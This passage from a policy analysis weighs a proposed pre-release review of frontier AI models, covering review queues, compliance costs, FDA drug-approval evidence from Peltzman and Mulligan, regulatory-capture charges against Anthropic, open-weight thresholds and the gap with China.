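| On the first day of the developer's tests | 2 days | 4% |
| Halfway through them | 16 days | 33% |
| After they end | 30 days | 61% |

Hassabis's plan, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release, which leaves room for the first arrangement. But the testers would be examining an unfinished product, and if the developer changed a filter in the third week, they would have to repeat some of their work. A workable rule would let the review start early and reserve a few days at the end for checking late changes. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise.

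David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, expects something much slower. He called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Queues are a real danger even when each review is quick. A team that takes exactly 30 days per model can test about 12 models a year. If developers submit models at random times, the average wait before testing starts is

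30 days × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

where *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use. With six models a year, the wait is about 15 days. With ten it is 69 days, and with eleven it is 141. An agency that wants short queues therefore has to pay for testers who will sometimes have little to do, which is hard to defend when Congress is looking for savings.

### What waits when a release waits

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, points out that developers recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release. Competitors then catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay shortens the most profitable period. He also thinks delay harms safety. Anthropic released Fable 5 with very strict filters, and he thinks the company needed to watch large numbers of people use the model to learn how to make the filters less annoying without weakening them. A limited release would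 provide some of that experience, but a few dozen partners will not try everything that millions of customers would.

Pre-release review also delays defensive work in cybersecurity. A hospital that cannot use a new model to find flaws in its software remains exposed to anyone who finds them another way. The delay adds little risk while attackers have no comparable model, but that period is short. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A developer that released a model immediately would therefore give defenders about 120 days before attackers could run something similar without any filters, and a 30-day review would reduce that to about 90 days.

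Early access for trusted partners would spare large banks and software companies the month's delay, but small firms and foreign governments would probably still have to wait. Britain has begun to assess how this might harm it. Kahn relays a Financial Times report that the suspension of Fable 5 helped prompt the assessment, partly because even a short delay could leave British companies more vulnerable to attacks that use AI.

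Immediate release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders, and the filters meant to prevent misuse may fail. The month-long review is therefore worth the delay if testers find a serious weakness in the filters, but if they find nothing, defenders have lost time.

### What happened to new drugs after 1962

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on whether an approval rule slows innovation. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over clinical testing. The average number of new chemical entities (drugs with a chemical formula nobody had sold before) fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

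Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how much of the fall was due to the law. He used a statistical model to predict the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. Fitted to the years 1948–62, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the rest of the decade if the law had not changed. By this estimate, the law accounted for the whole fall. He also compared the United States with Britain, and found that 1.13 new drugs came out in the United States for every one in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

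Peltzman used expert ratings to check whether the missing drugs were useless, in which case having fewer drugs could still be good for patients. He concluded that the useful drugs people lost were worth far more than the money they saved on bad ones, and he put the net loss to consumers at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

The estimate rests on 15 annual observations, and other economists soon offered different explanations for the fall, such as a shortage of promising compounds and greater caution among companies after thalidomide. The comparison with Britain is some evidence against the first explanation, since a shortage of compounds would have reduced the British figures too. Peltzman's paper also leaves out the law's effect on drug safety, which he treated separately. A similar estimate for an AI law that checked only the listed risks would miss the law's most important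 benefit if it left out safety.

Peltzman's result is also narrower than people often assume, because he measured the cost of the requirements added in 1962, which were proof of effectiveness, tighter control of trials and an open-ended review. The FDA already had to consider a drug's safety before then, and companies were introducing about 40 new drugs a year under that rule. An AI law that required tests for a few severe dangers within a fixed period would be more like the earlier rule. Peltzman's warning would apply much more strongly if Congress let the regulator ask for more evidence indefinitely or judge whether a model was useful.

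*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) largely accepts Peltzman's original finding and adds a cost that he had missed. While people wait for an approved treatment, many use something the FDA does not control, which may be worse than the product under review. Mulligan saw this with COVID-19 vaccines. Similarly, a customer waiting for a cleared AI model could easily download an uncleared one.

#### Whether fees make reviews faster

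Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has to meet performance goals. According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, the median approval time was 29 months in 1987 and fell to 17 months within two years of the law. The fee for one application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016. The FDA also made more use of faster routes for important drugs. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals with priority review more than doubled after the fees began.

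Fees alone did not speed up the approval of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Congress introduced the fees in 2012, but the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 law worked because companies, patients and the FDA all gained from it, whereas faster approval of generics takes money from established manufacturers. Generic approvals rose from 54 a month to 73 after 2017, when a new FDA commissioner made competition a priority and Congress told the agency which applications to review first.

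An AI agency could charge fees too, but it would have to be far quicker than the FDA. During a 17-month review, the lead on Epoch's index would typically change about ten times. Deadlines could speed up reviews, but there is some evidence that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Amodei evidently considers slow approval a problem in medicine. In the June essay in which he proposed blocking dangerous AI models, he also called for faster FDA approval of drugs discovered by AI, Axios reported.

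### What compliance would cost

There are few public estimates of what compliance would cost a frontier developer, and Anthropic's framework does not estimate the cost of the duties it lists. Besides the tests and reports, those duties include regular attacks on the company's own defences, monitoring for attempts to copy its models, and anonymous channels through which employees can report danger. Most of these duties cost about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

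A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. Forty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year. A thousand AI chips for testing would cost another $26 million at the price used earlier, and an outside evaluator might charge $4 million, for a total of $50 million. A company that already tests its models thoroughly might spend only $10 million more than it does now, while one that had to rebuild its security against foreign spies might spend $200 million. The table shows these amounts as a share of annual revenue:

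| Extra cost per year | Revenue of $500 million (Anthropic's threshold) | Revenue of $5 billion | Revenue of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| $50 million | 10% | 1% | 0.08% |
| $200 million | 40% | 4% | 0.3% |

The last column roughly matches Anthropic's situation. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that its annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. The middle estimate would be a serious burden for a company at the threshold but negligible for Anthropic. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the difference between the columns would remain.

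### The charge that incumbents want the rules

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and that it mainly works to their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each existing company but costs each customer only a little, so customers have less reason to fight it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

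Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline routes after 1978, but the FAA, a separate safety regulator, went on certifying aircraft. Safety approval therefore does not have to restrict entry in the way Stigler described, as long as the regulator has no power to decide how many companies the market needs.

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Sacks was accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture" by October 2025. At that time the company supported disclosure laws but had not yet asked for a power to block models. The June 2026 essay revived the charge in a stronger form. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Anthropic to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs could never enter the market.

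The drug figures give that comparison some support. Mulligan cites an FDA finding that a generic sold for 6% less than the brand-name drug when one manufacturer had approval to make it, but 48% less when two did. A slow approval process can therefore be very profitable for companies that already have approval, even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". The claim is second-hand and nobody has produced a recording, so it adds little to the argument.

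Anthropic's financial interest is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the company, then valued at $965 billion, suggested a slowdown in AI development days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Rules that made its products look powerful and safe could help the sale. But warnings that the industry may need to slow down could frighten investors, so the timing does not show which effect the company expected.

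#### What the proposals themselves suggest

Some people who want strict regulation complain that Anthropic's proposals ask too little of developers, whereas a company that wanted rules mainly to keep rivals out would have reason to propose expensive ones. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #173*, called the developer duties in the June framework "not ambitious". Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

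Weak rules can also benefit an incumbent, because a large company gains from having a single, predictable and fairly mild regulator, regardless of how the rules affect its competitors. The October draft's limits on state laws and other federal agencies fit this motive better than a plan to exclude start-ups. Critics who look only for barriers to entry may overlook this motive.

Amodei replied to Baker and Sacks in a post on X. Fortune (2026) reported that he rejected as false the choice between regulation that leads to capture and the wide distribution of AI. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or spending, and others apply only to the most advanced models.

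Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He concedes that chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but argues that the public is still better off with them. The comparison is fair about the value of safety rules but less helpful about competition, because opening a restaurant costs far less than developing an advanced AI model.

### How the thresholds treat a newcomer

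Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most small companies. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model, or trains a modest model of its own, would have no new duties. Most of those companies, however, are Anthropic's customers or compete with it only in small markets.

A newcomer that wants to build a frontier model has to spend heavily before it earns anything. If it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent $1.2 billion a year on research, the framework would cover it before its first sale. During a 30-day review, an established developer can keep selling its old model, but the newcomer would have nothing to sell and would spend about $100 million at that rate.

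A company that reaches the threshold through revenue can become less profitable by growing. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year and the company's profit before that expense is 20% of revenue. Its annual profit would fall from about $100 million to about $50 million as revenue passed $500 million, and revenue would have to reach $750 million for profit to recover. Some companies in that position would sell themselves to a larger rival or delay their growth.

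Proposing rules that also bind the proposer is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it sounds, because the same $50 million takes half of the smaller company's profit and almost none of Anthropic's. A law's sponsors could fix much of this imbalance by phasing in the duties over two years, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and paying for a newcomer's first evaluation from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act already has separate tiers for larger developers, which makes the increase in duties more gradual. Putting newcomers first in the queue would also help, and would delay established developers only briefly.

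### How they treat publishers of open-weight models

Open-weight developers currently escape some of the compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just below Anthropic's threshold. Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker open-weight model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and would be above the threshold. The threshold does not single out open models, although the next generation of them may well exceed it.

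A law can favour closed models without mentioning open ones. Above the regulatory threshold, the rules would be harder on a developer that publishes its model's weights than on one that sells access. The publisher may earn nothing from the model itself, and so have no sales revenue to pay an evaluator. It also cannot pass the evaluation by relying on filters, as a closed developer might.

Amodei told his critics that he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open weights while addressing their particular risks. He also argued that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing. That is true of the largest models, but a hospital or university that can run a model itself does not depend on its developer's permission.

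The charge of regulatory capture is most persuasive for open-weight models, since refusing to clear one would remove a free competitor to the companies that proposed the rule. The safety argument is also strongest for these models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. To help distinguish refusals based on safety from those that protect incumbents, a law could require the regulator to name the specific danger that justifies a refusal, and to review the decision once closed models with the same capabilities have been in use for several months without serious harm.

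### The race with China

Sacks also argues that an approval agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which he does not expect to adopt the same limits. The size of the American lead determines how much this matters. In Epoch AI's data, the best Chinese model by June 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released on 19 May with a score of 153.2. The first American model above that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.4 on 18 November 2025. That puts China about six months behind, although both scores are uncertain by several points. This estimate also depends on which models companies have chosen to release.

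If every American release came 30 days later, the gap between publicly available American and Chinese models would shrink from about 182 days to 152. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because developers could keep training new models while the agency examined finished ones. A Chinese developer that learns from the answers of American models would also get those answers a month later.

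A rule that also covers internal use could cause a longer delay. Amodei's November proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to build the next one, and these delays can add up. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would put off superintelligence by 126 days. If they are right and China does not slow down at all, that would use up more than two-thirds of a six-month lead. The objection about China is therefore much more serious for limits on AI research than for a review before public release.

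Kahn doubts that China is free of such rules, since it already has stricter requirements on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. The Chinese government also usually takes months to accept filings for chatbots, though mostly for political reasons. Kahn notes that the United States could exempt models built for national security, though he thinks this is probably a bad idea. He adds that the country won the Cold War with strict rules on nuclear material. Even without an exemption, American officials could use a new model during the review, so the delay would mainly affect businesses and foreign customers.

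Ball answers the objection by arguing that developers already face unpredictable delays. He compares these developers with cryptocurrency companies, which came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration's enforcement campaign against them.

The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, less than a 30-day review, so clear rules would not necessarily have been faster. If one release in five led to an 18-day suspension, the average delay would be 3.6 days per release. A review that added two days by running alongside the developer's own tests would cause less delay than that, while one that added 30 days by starting after those tests would cause far more. But this average understates the harm of a sudden suspension, because customers who have already built a product on the model lose it without warning, whereas they can plan around a known release date.

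A law would make release dates predictable only if it also stopped officials from using export controls against a cleared model.
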